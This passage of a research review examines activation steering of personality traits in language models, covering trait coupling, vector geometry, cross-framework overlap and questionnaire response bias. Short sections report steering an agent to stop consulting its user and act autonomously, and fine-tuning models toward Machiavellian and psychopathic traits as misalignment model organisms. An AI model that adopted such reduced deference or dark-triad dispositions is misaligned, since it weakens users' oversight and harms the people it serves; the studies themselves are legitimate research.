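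Some coupling is realistic, since traits also go together in people. But agreeableness and conscientiousness scores correlate at only about 0.2 on one human questionnaire, so a more agreeable person should be only slightly more conscientious. Here, conscientiousness moved about three-quarters as far as agreeableness.

Good versus bad doesn't fully explain the pattern. Steering conscientiousness up lowered extraversion, while steering extraversion barely changed conscientiousness. One of the other alterations to the directions came closer to isolating a trait. It removes overlap from the directions one at a time, so the result depends on their order, and in Llama it happened to reverse the conscientiousness direction. Steering with that direction moved conscientiousness by 3.00 points and openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by no more than 0.22, but it also moved extraversion by 2.33.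 In Ministral, the same procedure changed agreeableness as much as conscientiousness.

Part of the coupling may come from the judge. The Big Five Inventory, the questionnaire behind the test, has ten items for openness, nine for conscientiousness, and eight for extraversion. When these traits are steered, the average differences are multiples of 1/10, 1/9, and 1/8, respectively. So the judge probably rated each answer to the steered trait's questions on all five traits. An answer about trying new styles of painting gives little evidence of anxiety, and a judge that has to rate anxiety anyway will rely on tone and on assumptions about which traits go together, as human raters do.

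In the earlier study, making the directions strictly perpendicular greatly weakened the steering. In the later one, the steering kept most of its strength, but the text became less fluent. For openness, the fluency ratings with the original directions were 5.0 when steering up and 3.8 when steering down. With the perpendicular directions, they were about 4.4 and 2.8. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim suggest that the overlap between the original directions contains something necessary for fluent text.

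The size of a side effect, and even its sign, can depend on how researchers measure it. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) strengthened a single feature for neuroticism and tested the model on tasks that require particular skills. Performance fell on organisation, responsibility and rule-following, which resembles the drop in conscientiousness in the table. People high in neuroticism tend to do worse on tasks that demand sustained self-control, so the model may have learned a real association. However, its score for social warmth rose from 0.47 with the feature weakened to 0.56 with it strengthened, whereas neuroticism made Llama much less agreeable in Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's test.

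### Why perpendicular pushes can have the same effect

A steering vector acts on behaviour through all the layers that follow, and those layers may combine directions that were perpendicular at the point where the researcher added them. Suppose the steered layer has two coordinates, x and y, and the later layers compute

openness = x + 0.8y

extraversion = 0.8x + y

Pushing along (1, 0) raises openness by 1 and extraversion by 0.8. Pushing along (0, 1) raises openness by 0.8 and extraversion by 1. Pushing along either direction has nearly the same effect, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

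To raise openness alone, the push has to be perpendicular to the weights that produce extraversion, which are (0.8, 1). The direction (1, −0.8) meets that condition and raises openness by 0.36. But it is 1.28 units long, so a push of length 1 raises openness by only 0.28, less than a third of what a push of that length could achieve if extraversion were allowed to change. Making up the difference takes a longer push, and long pushes can turn a model's output into gibberish. Real layers also aren't linear, so the weights change with the prompt, and a push that leaves extraversion unchanged on one prompt may change it on another.

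The reverse problem is that geometrically different vectors can change behaviour in equivalent ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found this in tests on two models and five traits. They added perpendicular components to steering vectors, extracted vectors by other methods and varied the prompts. Steering vectors are non-identifiable in the sense that behaviour doesn't single out one vector, so steering a trait successfully doesn't show that the model stores the trait along that direction.

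The cosine between two steering vectors can understate or overstate how similar their effects are. Suppose a model has three coordinates and its extraversion depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, so they seem to steer nearly separate traits, but both change extraversion by the same amount. Now suppose extraversion depends on the first coordinate, openness on the second, and nothing on the third. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.9, although one changes only extraversion and the other only openness.

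Venkatesh and Kurapath describe this limit as "representational, not functional", and the vectors in their experiments still reliably changed behaviour as intended. The cosines also remain meaningful, since a difference of means describes how activations differ between two sets of texts. But only measurements of behaviour can show whether a model can express one trait without another. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't test whether extra constraints, such as requiring the directions to be statistically independent, would single out one vector.

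### One agency axis or several?

The most dramatic claim that traits move together concerns traits outside the Big Five. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. Yap then ran the model on 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, one without steering and 35 with it, for 1,800 runs in total.

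Autonomy steering worked well. At a strength of 2, average questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in tool calls was large, with a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.01.

All five steering vectors raised the autonomy score, with effect sizes from 0.52 to 1.29. The persistence and risk vectors affected autonomy most, much more than they affected the traits they were meant to change. The deference vector made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

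The scoring explains part of this. A run counts as deferential if the model asks the user at least once and as autonomous if it never asks, so the two scores are one measurement with the sign reversed. A run in which the model does nothing also counts as autonomous, though inaction is poor evidence of independence. This affects the persistence and risk vectors most, because they mainly stopped the model from asking and didn't get it to do anything else. In the condition Yap reports as best for the risk vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, up from 38% without steering.

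All 35 steered conditions use trait vectors. Steering with a random vector of similar size would have shown whether any large disturbance stops the model from asking. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the shared effect is about agency.

The three vectors that made the model act also led it to use different tools. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. With the deference vector, 63% were web searches and the rest were spread across the other tools. Yap treats these differences as secondary, but they may matter a lot to someone who uses the agent.

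The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap infers that steering in several distinct directions produces the same behaviour. That is possible, for the reasons above, but most of the vectors come from different layers, which makes their cosine similarities hard to interpret.

### Directions that predict a trait without moving it

Yap's study makes a better-controlled comparison between the vectors for risk and tool use, which come from the same layer and the same autoencoder. Their probes predicted the trait labels almost equally well, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792, and the vectors had similar lengths. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but the risk vector only suppressed activity, whatever its strength. So the risk probe detected a pattern that accompanies risk-taking but doesn't produce it when strengthened.

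Frising and Balcells ran into the same problem with the Big Five. Directions taken from activations at the last token of the prompt separated trait adjectives cleanly but didn't steer the model reliably. Directions averaged over the whole prompt worked better. In one test, the model had to choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering strength increased, its choices moved gradually from introverted to extraverted. On open-ended prompts, such as describing a difficult decision, the same kind of steering made little visible difference.

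The directions can therefore be used to detect traits but mostly fail to change them, so they are weak evidence for independent control and no evidence against it. If steering barely changes extraversion, it will barely change agreeableness either, so the lack of a side effect doesn't show whether the traits are separate.

How researchers apply a direction also affects which traits they can steer. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared three interventions on small Llama models: adding a direction to the activations, steering with a probe, and removing a direction. Only addition could reliably raise and lower all five traits, even though all three interventions used the same direction. Agreeableness and extraversion responded best, while neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. In Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's test, steering neuroticism in Ministral barely changed neuroticism but moved extraversion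 by more than a point.

### Smaller side effects

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, make the strongest case that traits can move separately. They built ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait, by prompting the model to show or suppress the trait and taking the difference between the average activations. They call the vectors approximately orthogonal, but some pairs were far from it, with cosines of 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless.

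The effects on behaviour overlapped much less than the vectors did. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of 0.601. Steering with the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a 100-point scale and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The 15.4-point rise in carelessness was 18% of the 83.8-point rise in nervousness. The carelessness score could have gone much higher, since steering with the careless vector could raise it to 96.2.

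In Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's table, steering neuroticism changed conscientiousness by 77% as much as it changed neuroticism. That is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' 18% for nervous and careless, which are roughly the same pair of traits. The studies used different models and vectors, but the test questions may explain more of the gap. Feng and colleagues' unsteered carelessness score is identical to the one in their separate test of the careless vector, so they apparently measured carelessness with questions designed to reveal it. If Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's judge was instead guessing at conscientiousness from answers about nervousness, their figure would be too high.

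A second test held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate one. Each unit of compassion raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by about 0.6, a ratio of roughly 8.8 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both scores were already high at the start, at 91 and 85 out of 100. Chatbot training makes models agreeable by default, and a score near its ceiling has little room to rise even if the vector affects it. Feng and colleagues report detailed cross-effects only for these two pairs, so we don't know, for example, how much the outgoing vector increases carelessness.

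Side effects also seem to be additive. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. If this held generally, a researcher could measure each side effect once and cancel it with another vector.

### Combining traits that don't usually go together

A model with only a good-to-bad axis couldn't be extraverted and disagreeable at once, since raising its extraversion would also raise its agreeableness. Feng and colleagues found that subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) tried a harder profile in Llama-3-8B, with high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism.

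They first trained a probe for each trait independently and steered with all three, which mostly failed. Each probe was trained on activations from an unsteered model, but steering with one probe makes the activations in later layers unlike any in the next probe's training data. The independently trained directions also overlapped, especially those for extraversion and openness.

Their alternative, sequential adaptive steering, trains the probes in order. After training the first, they steer the model with it at random strengths and train the second probe on a mixture of steered and unsteered activations. The random steering makes the first trait vary independently of the second, so the second probe becomes insensitive to that variation. In the same way, the third probe becomes insensitive to steering along both earlier directions. The overlap between the directions fell sharply.

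| Method | Extraversion (goal: higher) | Neuroticism (goal: higher) | Agreeableness (goal: lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so a sharp rise usually means the writing has become less coherent. The sequential probes moved every trait much further than the independent ones and degraded the text less.

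This is better evidence of separation than any cosine similarity, because the model expressed a combination of traits that a single good-to-bad axis rules out. However, it is only one profile, Hoppe and colleagues tuned the steering strengths to reach it, and the model's answers were at most 20 tokens long. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer against the questionnaire item that prompted it, which left less room for inferring one trait from another. The result also doesn't prove that the original directions misrepresented the model, because training a probe to ignore extraversion can find a usable direction for neuroticism whether or not the model normally separates the two.

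A written description can override steering. When Frising and Balcells added the description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model kept choosing extraverted statements even as they steered it harder towards introversion, until its output broke down. If a description of Ruth works the same way, the side effects of a steering vector are weak evidence of how precisely a model can follow that description.

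## Do different personality frameworks share the same directions?

Different personality frameworks probably share directions to some extent, but the evidence is indirect. To test this directly, researchers would need to find one model's directions for every trait in two frameworks, then measure how much the two sets overlap in activation space. Hardly anyone has done this. Most studies build directions for a single framework, and those that cover several tend to compare traits only within each one.

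*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* examines Big Five traits, MBTI traits and an ad hoc collection of traits in three families of models. Within both the Big Five and MBTI, the trait vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. The effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set contains, was 97% to 99% for these two frameworks and 85% for the ad hoc collection. But independence within each framework doesn't rule out shared directions between them, since a model could still use one direction for both Big Five openness and MBTI intuition. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) extracts directions for the six HEXACO traits and for sycophancy but none for the Big Five, so it doesn't show whether HEXACO and the Big Five share directions.

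### One trait with two names

Some human frameworks overlap because psychologists have given the same trait two names. Treating the two names as two traits is called the jangle fallacy. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of grit and conscientiousness, since the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either. A model that uses one direction for both may therefore be representing people correctly. The reverse mistake, the jingle fallacy, is treating different things as one because they share a name. Both mistakes are easy to make in a field where one database lists more than 38,000 constructs (the traits and other qualities that tests are meant to measure).

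In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) searched for jingle and jangle fallacies in a public collection of 459 personality scales. They trained an embedding model on pairs of questionnaire items, represented each scale by the average embedding of its items, and embedded the scales' names separately. They counted a pair of scales as a candidate jangle if the items were very similar (a cosine of at least 0.64) but the names were not (at most 0.25). They found 164 candidate jangles and 340 candidate jingles. The exact counts mean little because the cut-offs are based on the assumption that the collection contains between 5 and 100 distinct constructs.

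Most of the candidate jangles arose because the scales shared items. For example, a conscientiousness scale from one inventory and an organization scale from another had seven items in common, including "follow a schedule". The candidate pairs shared an average of 3.8 items out of a possible 9.7, and only seven pairs shared none.

Wulff and Mata also checked the embeddings against people's answers. For scales whose answers the model had not been trained on, the predicted and actual strengths of the correlations between scales correlated at 0.63. So the wording of two scales predicts much of how closely they are related in people, but it leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. The test left out whether the correlations were positive or negative, so it doesn't show that the embeddings distinguish a trait from its opposite.

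### An atlas of 44 frameworks

The widest comparison of frameworks so far, *A Survey and Computational Atlas of Personality Models* (Raetano, Gregor and Tamang, 2026), also uses embeddings. It covers 44 frameworks from seven research disciplines, in areas such as clinical diagnosis, narcissism, motivation and conflict resolution. It encodes each construct as a "factor chain", a structured list of the adjectives, synonyms, verbs and nouns that distinguish it, then embeds the chains and trains classifiers to recognize the constructs.

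The classifiers were correct on 86.8% of the items that people had written for published questionnaires, a useful check because these items come from outside the atlas. The encoding also held up when a panel of language models judged it and when the researchers repeated it with other generators.

Raetano and colleagues grouped the constructs by their embeddings and found 15 clusters that cut across the seven disciplines and roughly followed established diagnostic boundaries. The disciplines themselves did not form coherent clusters. We would expect this pattern if researchers in different fields had been studying some of the same traits under different names.

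We would also expect this result if the frameworks merely used the same words to describe different traits. A clinician's scale for grandiosity and an employer's scale for leadership might both use "confident", "bold" and "dominate", although many good leaders aren't grandiose. The factor chains make this more likely because they consist of the kind of vocabulary that frameworks share. Raetano and colleagues also warn that shared vocabulary "alone is not sufficient evidence for construct equivalence". They recommend the atlas for exploring and choosing frameworks, not as a replacement for validated tests.

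The usual way to settle such a question is to give people both questionnaires, but *What are we really measuring?* argues that item wording can drive the factors in human data too, independently of the items' psychological content. Two sets of items may form separate factors because they use different vocabularies, even if they measure the same thing.

The classifiers' accuracy suggests that the embeddings can distinguish more than the 15 clusters, since a classifier can tell apart constructs that are close enough to fall in the same cluster. The atlas is therefore good evidence that psychologists describe different traits in overlapping ways, but weak evidence that the embeddings lose the distinctions between those traits.

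### Rebuilding joint Jungian directions

Zai and colleagues worked with activations, but only within one framework. They found steering directions for each of the eight Jungian functions and for pairs of functions. For introverted thinking combined with extraverted intuition, for example, they added each character's two scores and compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest, as before. They did this for twelve pairs in three models.

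They then tried to rebuild each joint direction from the two single ones, using least squares to find the weights that came closest:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The residual is the length of the part of the joint direction that the weighted sum doesn't reproduce. Every joint direction has length 1, so a residual of 0 means the two single directions reproduce it exactly, and a residual of 1 means they reproduce none of it. For comparison, Zai and colleagues also tried to rebuild a random vector and the joint direction of two unrelated functions.

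| What two single directions had to rebuild | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own joint direction | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| The joint direction of two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| A random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared residual is the share of the joint direction's squared length that a pair does not account for. In Llama, the right pair accounts for 1 − 0.38² = 86% of the squared length, and an unrelated pair accounts for 1 − 0.77² = 41%. If the functions had nothing in common, the unrelated pair would account for almost none of it, as with the random vector. So the directions for different functions share a large component.

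We can estimate how similar the directions are with a simple model. Suppose that any two single directions have the same cosine similarity ρ, and that each joint direction is exactly the sum of its two parts. The cosine between a joint direction and the closest combination of two unrelated functions is then 2ρ/(1 + ρ). A residual of 0.77 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.47 and a residual of 0.38 to ρ ≈ 0.86. On this estimate, Gemma's directions for the eight functions are nearly the same. Its low residual for the right pair is therefore not evidence that it combines functions especially well. For half of its joint directions, one of the two functions had a weight of 0.15 or less, so the combination consisted almost entirely of the other.

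The common component may have little to do with Jung's functions. Characters answered each statement on a scale from 1 to 5, and each function's score weights agreement with statements that describe the function at 0.7 and disagreement with statements that count against it at 0.3. A character who strongly agrees with everything scores 70 out of 100 on all eight functions, and one who strongly disagrees with everything scores 30. Characters who describe themselves favourably would also score higher on every function, because many of the statements that count against a function are criticisms, such as becoming "coldly critical" under stress. Without steering, Llama scored between about 75 and 90 on all eight functions. The high-scoring groups for different functions could therefore share a tendency to agree or to describe themselves favourably, and the subtraction would include that tendency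 in every direction.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.38 suggests that each function also has its own structure, but the way Zai and colleagues chose the characters probably exaggerates the gap. A character with one of the ten highest scores for introverted thinking has a good chance of also being in the top ten for thinking plus intuition. Both averages then include that character's activations, along with quirks unrelated to thinking. With only ten characters in each group, such quirks could also account for some of the remaining 0.38. Drawing the single and joint directions from separate halves of the 2,100 characters would remove the overlap and show how much the quirks matter.

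The residuals also varied a lot between pairs. Introverted intuition with extraverted thinking, the two leading functions of the INTJ type, was the easiest pair to rebuild in all three models (0.24 in Llama). Introverted sensing with extraverted intuition was the hardest (0.65).

Zai and colleagues also plotted the eight directions on their first two principal components. The two thinking functions lay close together, as did the two feeling functions, with thinking opposite feeling. For intuition and sensing, the inward and outward versions lay opposite each other. This matches Jung's distinction between functions for judging and functions for perceiving. However, PCA subtracts the average of the eight directions first, so two directions that share a large component can still appear as opposites. Zai and colleagues say their results aren't evidence for Jung's theory. They also didn't test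 whether a rebuilt direction changes a model's answers the same way the original joint direction does.

### Big Five profiles and risk-taking

The closest thing to a comparison between frameworks inside a model comes from research on risk. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering directions for risk-taking from four kinds of material:

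- Big Five profiles that never mention risk but match the profile of human risk-takers (high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism)
- descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure"
- instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game
- the model's own choices in a game, with no description at all

They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effects on questionnaires and two games. The questionnaires included a Big Five inventory and a survey about risky activities. In the games, players turn over cards or pump up a balloon, and can keep going for a larger reward at the risk of losing it.

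The Big Five and risk-description directions overlapped and had much the same effects. They changed questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but they changed play in the games more than random directions did in none of 40. Directions derived from the model's own choices had a clear effect on play in all 16 combinations and only weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Absolute cosine similarity was on average 0.41 higher between directions that changed the same kind of output than between directions that changed different kinds.

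Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the overlap mattered by removing from each vector the part it shared with other kinds of direction that affected questionnaire answers. Removing the part shared with one other kind at a time left about three-quarters of the effect (72% for risk descriptions and 76% for Big Five profiles). Removing the parts shared with all of these other kinds together left 7% and 33%, respectively. Most of these directions' effect on questionnaire answers therefore comes from a space they share with other descriptions or instructions about risk, although no single kind covers that whole space.

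This is evidence that directions from the Big Five and from another tradition can share an effect on a model. But the researchers chose this Big Five profile because it is associated with risk-taking in people, and "outgoing" and "energetic" are also natural words for someone who seeks thrills. To find out whether the model merges the two frameworks more than it should, we would need to repeat the test with Big Five profiles that are not linked to risk-taking.

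Wording also explains part of the effect. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve "shortcut" directions for surface features such as quantities, the answer format and a tendency to endorse the questionnaire's items. Removing these directions from the trait vectors left about two-thirds of the vectors' effect on questionnaires. The instructions had seemed to affect both answers and play, but removing the shortcut directions left only 32% of their effect on play. Much of the original effect on play came from cues about choosing larger numbers.

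The study shows that trait descriptions and choices in these games use different directions, but it may not have found a behavioural counterpart to the trait. When the researchers applied the directions from the model's own choices to the game they hadn't come from, only 7% of the effect remained. A direction that makes a model turn over more cards but hardly affects how far it pumps a balloon isn't a general disposition to take risks. The results therefore give only weak support to the idea that models have one representation of what a risk-taker is like and a separate one that controls how much risk they take.

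### Larger collections of traits

Studying traits from many sources together could show whether they share a few directions. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of these, 17 concerned how a clinician treats patients, 8 teaching young children, and 9 carrying out tasks as an agent. The other 19 were general traits, including the Big Five.

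For every trait, Zeng and colleagues compared how strongly the model expressed it with and without steering. They called a trait natural if the model expressed it strongly without steering and steering added little, steerable if steering added a lot to a lower starting level, and intractable if their method failed. All nine agent traits were natural in both models, as were six of the clinician traits, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged all six desirable. None of the ten clinician traits that the psychologist judged undesirable was natural in either model. Steering had its largest effects on styles that developers try to avoid, such as exaggeration.

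This division cuts across the four domains and runs roughly from what companies train a chatbot to do to what they train it not to do. The categories describe how much room a trait has to increase, so they don't establish a shared axis of desirability. Two traits can both be at their ceiling without having anything else in common. For example, patience towards a child and resourcefulness on a task were both natural in both models, but the models may represent them differently.

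Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40. The average cosine similarities for these outcomes were 0.13, −0.02 and 0.24, respectively. The average across all pairs works out to about 0.10, which suggests that the traits didn't all share one large component, although positive and negative values could partly cancel out.

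Similar traits sometimes interfered with each other. For example, "angry" and "evil" both weakened when the researchers applied them together. Steering in two related directions at full strength may be too much for the model, but the study didn't test this with random vectors. The audit covers far more kinds of behaviour than most, but it measures what steering can change and doesn't compare the directions for traits in different domains, because its cosines cover only the general traits.

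*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examines which traits move together across 73 to 89 versions of each of three base models, with each version prompted or trained towards some trait. The researchers ran factor analysis on the versions' trait scores and kept three factors. These matched closely across the three base models, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92, whereas random data would rarely exceed 0.58. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted the average side effect of each prompting or training method, so the factors can't simply reflect one method shifting every trait in the same way.

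That is good evidence that a few patterns of change recur in different models. It is less clear whether they match human personality factors, because the researchers named each pattern after the traits that loaded on it most strongly, and a pattern can fit the name of a human factor without being the same construct.

With closely related traits, the result can also depend on how the model scored before fine-tuning. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models scored highest on Machiavellianism both before fine-tuning and after being fine-tuned on narcissism, psychopathy or the whole dark triad. The later scores alone therefore don't show that fine-tuning collapsed the three traits into one. In the model trained on the whole triad, Machiavellianism rose from a baseline average of 2.73 to 3.99, narcissism from 2.65 to 3.76, and psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.57, the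 largest increase of the three. Psychologists also struggle to separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy in people, so the remaining overlap may not be a mistake.

### A direct test

The missing comparison needs a measure for whole sets of directions rather than single pairs, because a trait in one framework can be a blend of several in another. Eysenck's psychoticism, for example, is a blend of low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. If those two directions are perpendicular, an equal blend has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, even though the two together describe it completely.

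Principal angles solve this problem. The directions for a framework span a subspace, meaning everything that can be reached by combining them. To find the first principal angle, take one unit vector from each framework's subspace and choose the pair with the highest possible cosine. For the next angle, do the same using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until the smaller subspace runs out. In practice, the cosines σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix

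QₐᵀQᵦ

where the columns of Qₐ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one framework's subspace, and those of Qᵦ do the same for the other. With k principal angles, the average squared cosine summarizes the overlap:

overlap = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)/k

It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

Suppose each framework has two traits and activations have three coordinates. Framework A spans the plane of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and framework B spans the plane of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). They share the first direction, so σ₁ = 1. Their other directions have a cosine of 0.5, so σ₂ = 0.5. The overlap is (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625.

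Random planes are too weak a baseline for judging the overlap of 0.625. In a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, two random planes would have an average overlap of 2/3,584, or about 0.0006. In the Jungian study, even functions chosen because they were different had an overlap of 0.41 in Llama, which is hundreds of times higher than chance. That figure is 1 minus the squared residual, which equals the squared cosine between a direction and a plane. Almost any two traits could beat this baseline if the researchers found their directions with the same questionnaire and the same characters.

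### What the test would need to control

An overlap also needs an upper reference point, because imperfect measurements make identical frameworks look different. If a researcher estimates the same trait direction twice with independent errors, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, the two estimates have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other and an overlap of only 0.41. Researchers should therefore find the Big Five directions twice, from different characters and questions, and measure the overlap between the two sets. If that overlap were 0.45, an overlap of 0.41 between the Big Five and HEXACO would suggest that the frameworks share nearly the same directions, but if it were 0.95, the same 0.41 would suggest that they differ substantially.

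The choice of method could easily lower this reference point. Frising and Balcells found that in Llama 3.3 70B, the directions of highest variance for the same traits were nearly perpendicular when taken from different token positions. Regression directions were more consistent.

Shared wording would increase the overlap between frameworks. Researchers need to remove any items that appear in both frameworks' questionnaires. They also need to remove the trait names, since a model has read plenty of text about how MBTI types relate to the Big Five. Different writers should describe each framework. Researchers can then use the same prompts to build directions for something unrelated to personality, such as hobbies. If hobbies overlap with the Big Five about as much as HEXACO does, the prompts are producing the overlap. Researchers could also remove directions for surface features, as Kocielnik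 and colleagues did.

Researchers could also reduce the influence of prompts by using vectors derived from real people's writing, like those in *Personality Latents*. If those people had also taken a Big Five test, researchers could find the MBTI and Big Five directions in the same space and compare them.

Two frameworks can overlap just because both contain compliments and criticisms, so desirability needs a separate control. Suppose g is a direction from bad to good, and a and b are trait directions perpendicular to g and to each other. If framework A spans g and a, and framework B spans g and b, the principal cosines are 1 and 0, so the overlap is 0.5. Removing g from both reduces the overlap to 0.

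However, subtracting a good-to-bad direction may remove too much, because kindness is both a trait and something people approve of. Balancing the descriptions from the start is safer, and Dean Peabody's sets of four words work well for this. If we average "generous" with "extravagant", average "thrifty" with "stingy", and subtract one average from the other, each side contains a compliment and a criticism, so the difference is mostly about spending. This is harder for honesty-humility, since few compliments describe a greedy person. For that trait, researchers would have to report the overlap both before and after subtracting the good-to-bad direction.

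Even a well-controlled overlap needs to be compared with human data, because the frameworks also overlap in people. Canonical correlation does much the same calculation on questionnaire scores, finding the combinations of scores from two tests that correlate most strongly. The two sets of numbers wouldn't be on the same scale, but the same parts of the frameworks should match in both. For example, a model would be following the human pattern if it lined up openness with intuition, but not if it lined up neuroticism with an MBTI preference.

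The last step is to check whether the parts that don't overlap affect the model's behaviour. HEXACO has six traits and the Big Five has five, so if the six HEXACO directions are independent, at least one combination of them must be perpendicular to every Big Five direction. In people, we would expect honesty-humility to contribute a lot to what the Big Five leaves out. Researchers could steer a model along that leftover combination and ask what it would do after being overpaid for a survey, as Ruth was. If it became more or less likely to return the money while its sociability and orderliness stayed the same, the combination would capture a distinction that affects the model's behaviour and that the Big Five directions miss. If nothing changed, the combination could be noise, or the model could represent honesty somewhere the HEXACO directions don't capture.

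## Do models exaggerate the links between traits when they answer questionnaires?

Models often exaggerate the links between traits, but the reason depends on whether they answer as themselves or on behalf of people. When 50 chatbots fill in a questionnaire as themselves, each counts as one respondent, and the correlations show how chatbots differ from one another. If one model instead answers on behalf of 50 people, the correlations show how it portrays differences between people. Both kinds of study can produce a general factor, but only the second gives direct evidence of how a model represents people.

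### Models answering as themselves

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, compared five Big Five inventories for how well their questions suit language models, then gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Correlations can be this high even when the models hardly differ, because a correlation measures how consistently two scores vary together, regardless of how much they vary.

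One possible cause is a habit of giving high or low answers whatever the question. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this habit matters. They describe each answer as

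answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the response bias. The value of k is +1 for forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with average neuroticism (θ = 3) and a bias of +1 will answer 4 to "I worry about things" and also 4 to "I keep my cool". The worry item makes it look anxious, and the cool-headed item makes it look calm.

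Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 chatbots and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they averaged each respondent's raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. If traits drive the answers, respondents who agree more with one set should agree less with the other. For neuroticism, the two averages correlated at −0.82 in people but at +0.68 in models. If r is this correlation, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + r)/2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

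A bias this large can create a general factor even when the traits are unrelated. Suppose that five traits are uncorrelated across models, every item is forward-keyed, and each model has the same bias on all five scales. If bias accounts for 84% of the variance in each score, any two scores will correlate at 0.84, and the first principal component will explain (1 + 4 × 0.84)/5 = 87% of the variance. If half the items on each scale are reverse-keyed instead, the bias cancels out, the correlations fall to 0, and each component explains 20% of the variance.

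Meyer and colleagues found the same dependence on wording within single scales. Across 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less strongly the models' answers to different items correlated (r = −0.95). The average correlation between items was 0.61 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, which would normally suggest an excellent scale, but close to zero on balanced scales. The bias averaged 0.23 in the ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 in the average human profile.

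Response bias may not explain the merger that Zierahn and colleagues found. Their comparison of base models with the chatbot versions suggested that alignment training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. If this shift is stronger in some models than in others, scores on the desirable traits will rise together across models. A bias towards high answers makes a model look more agreeable and more neurotic on forward-keyed items, whereas a desirable self-image makes it look more agreeable but less neurotic. Meyer and colleagues' method counts that self-image as part of the trait, so their 81% to 90% doesn't include it.

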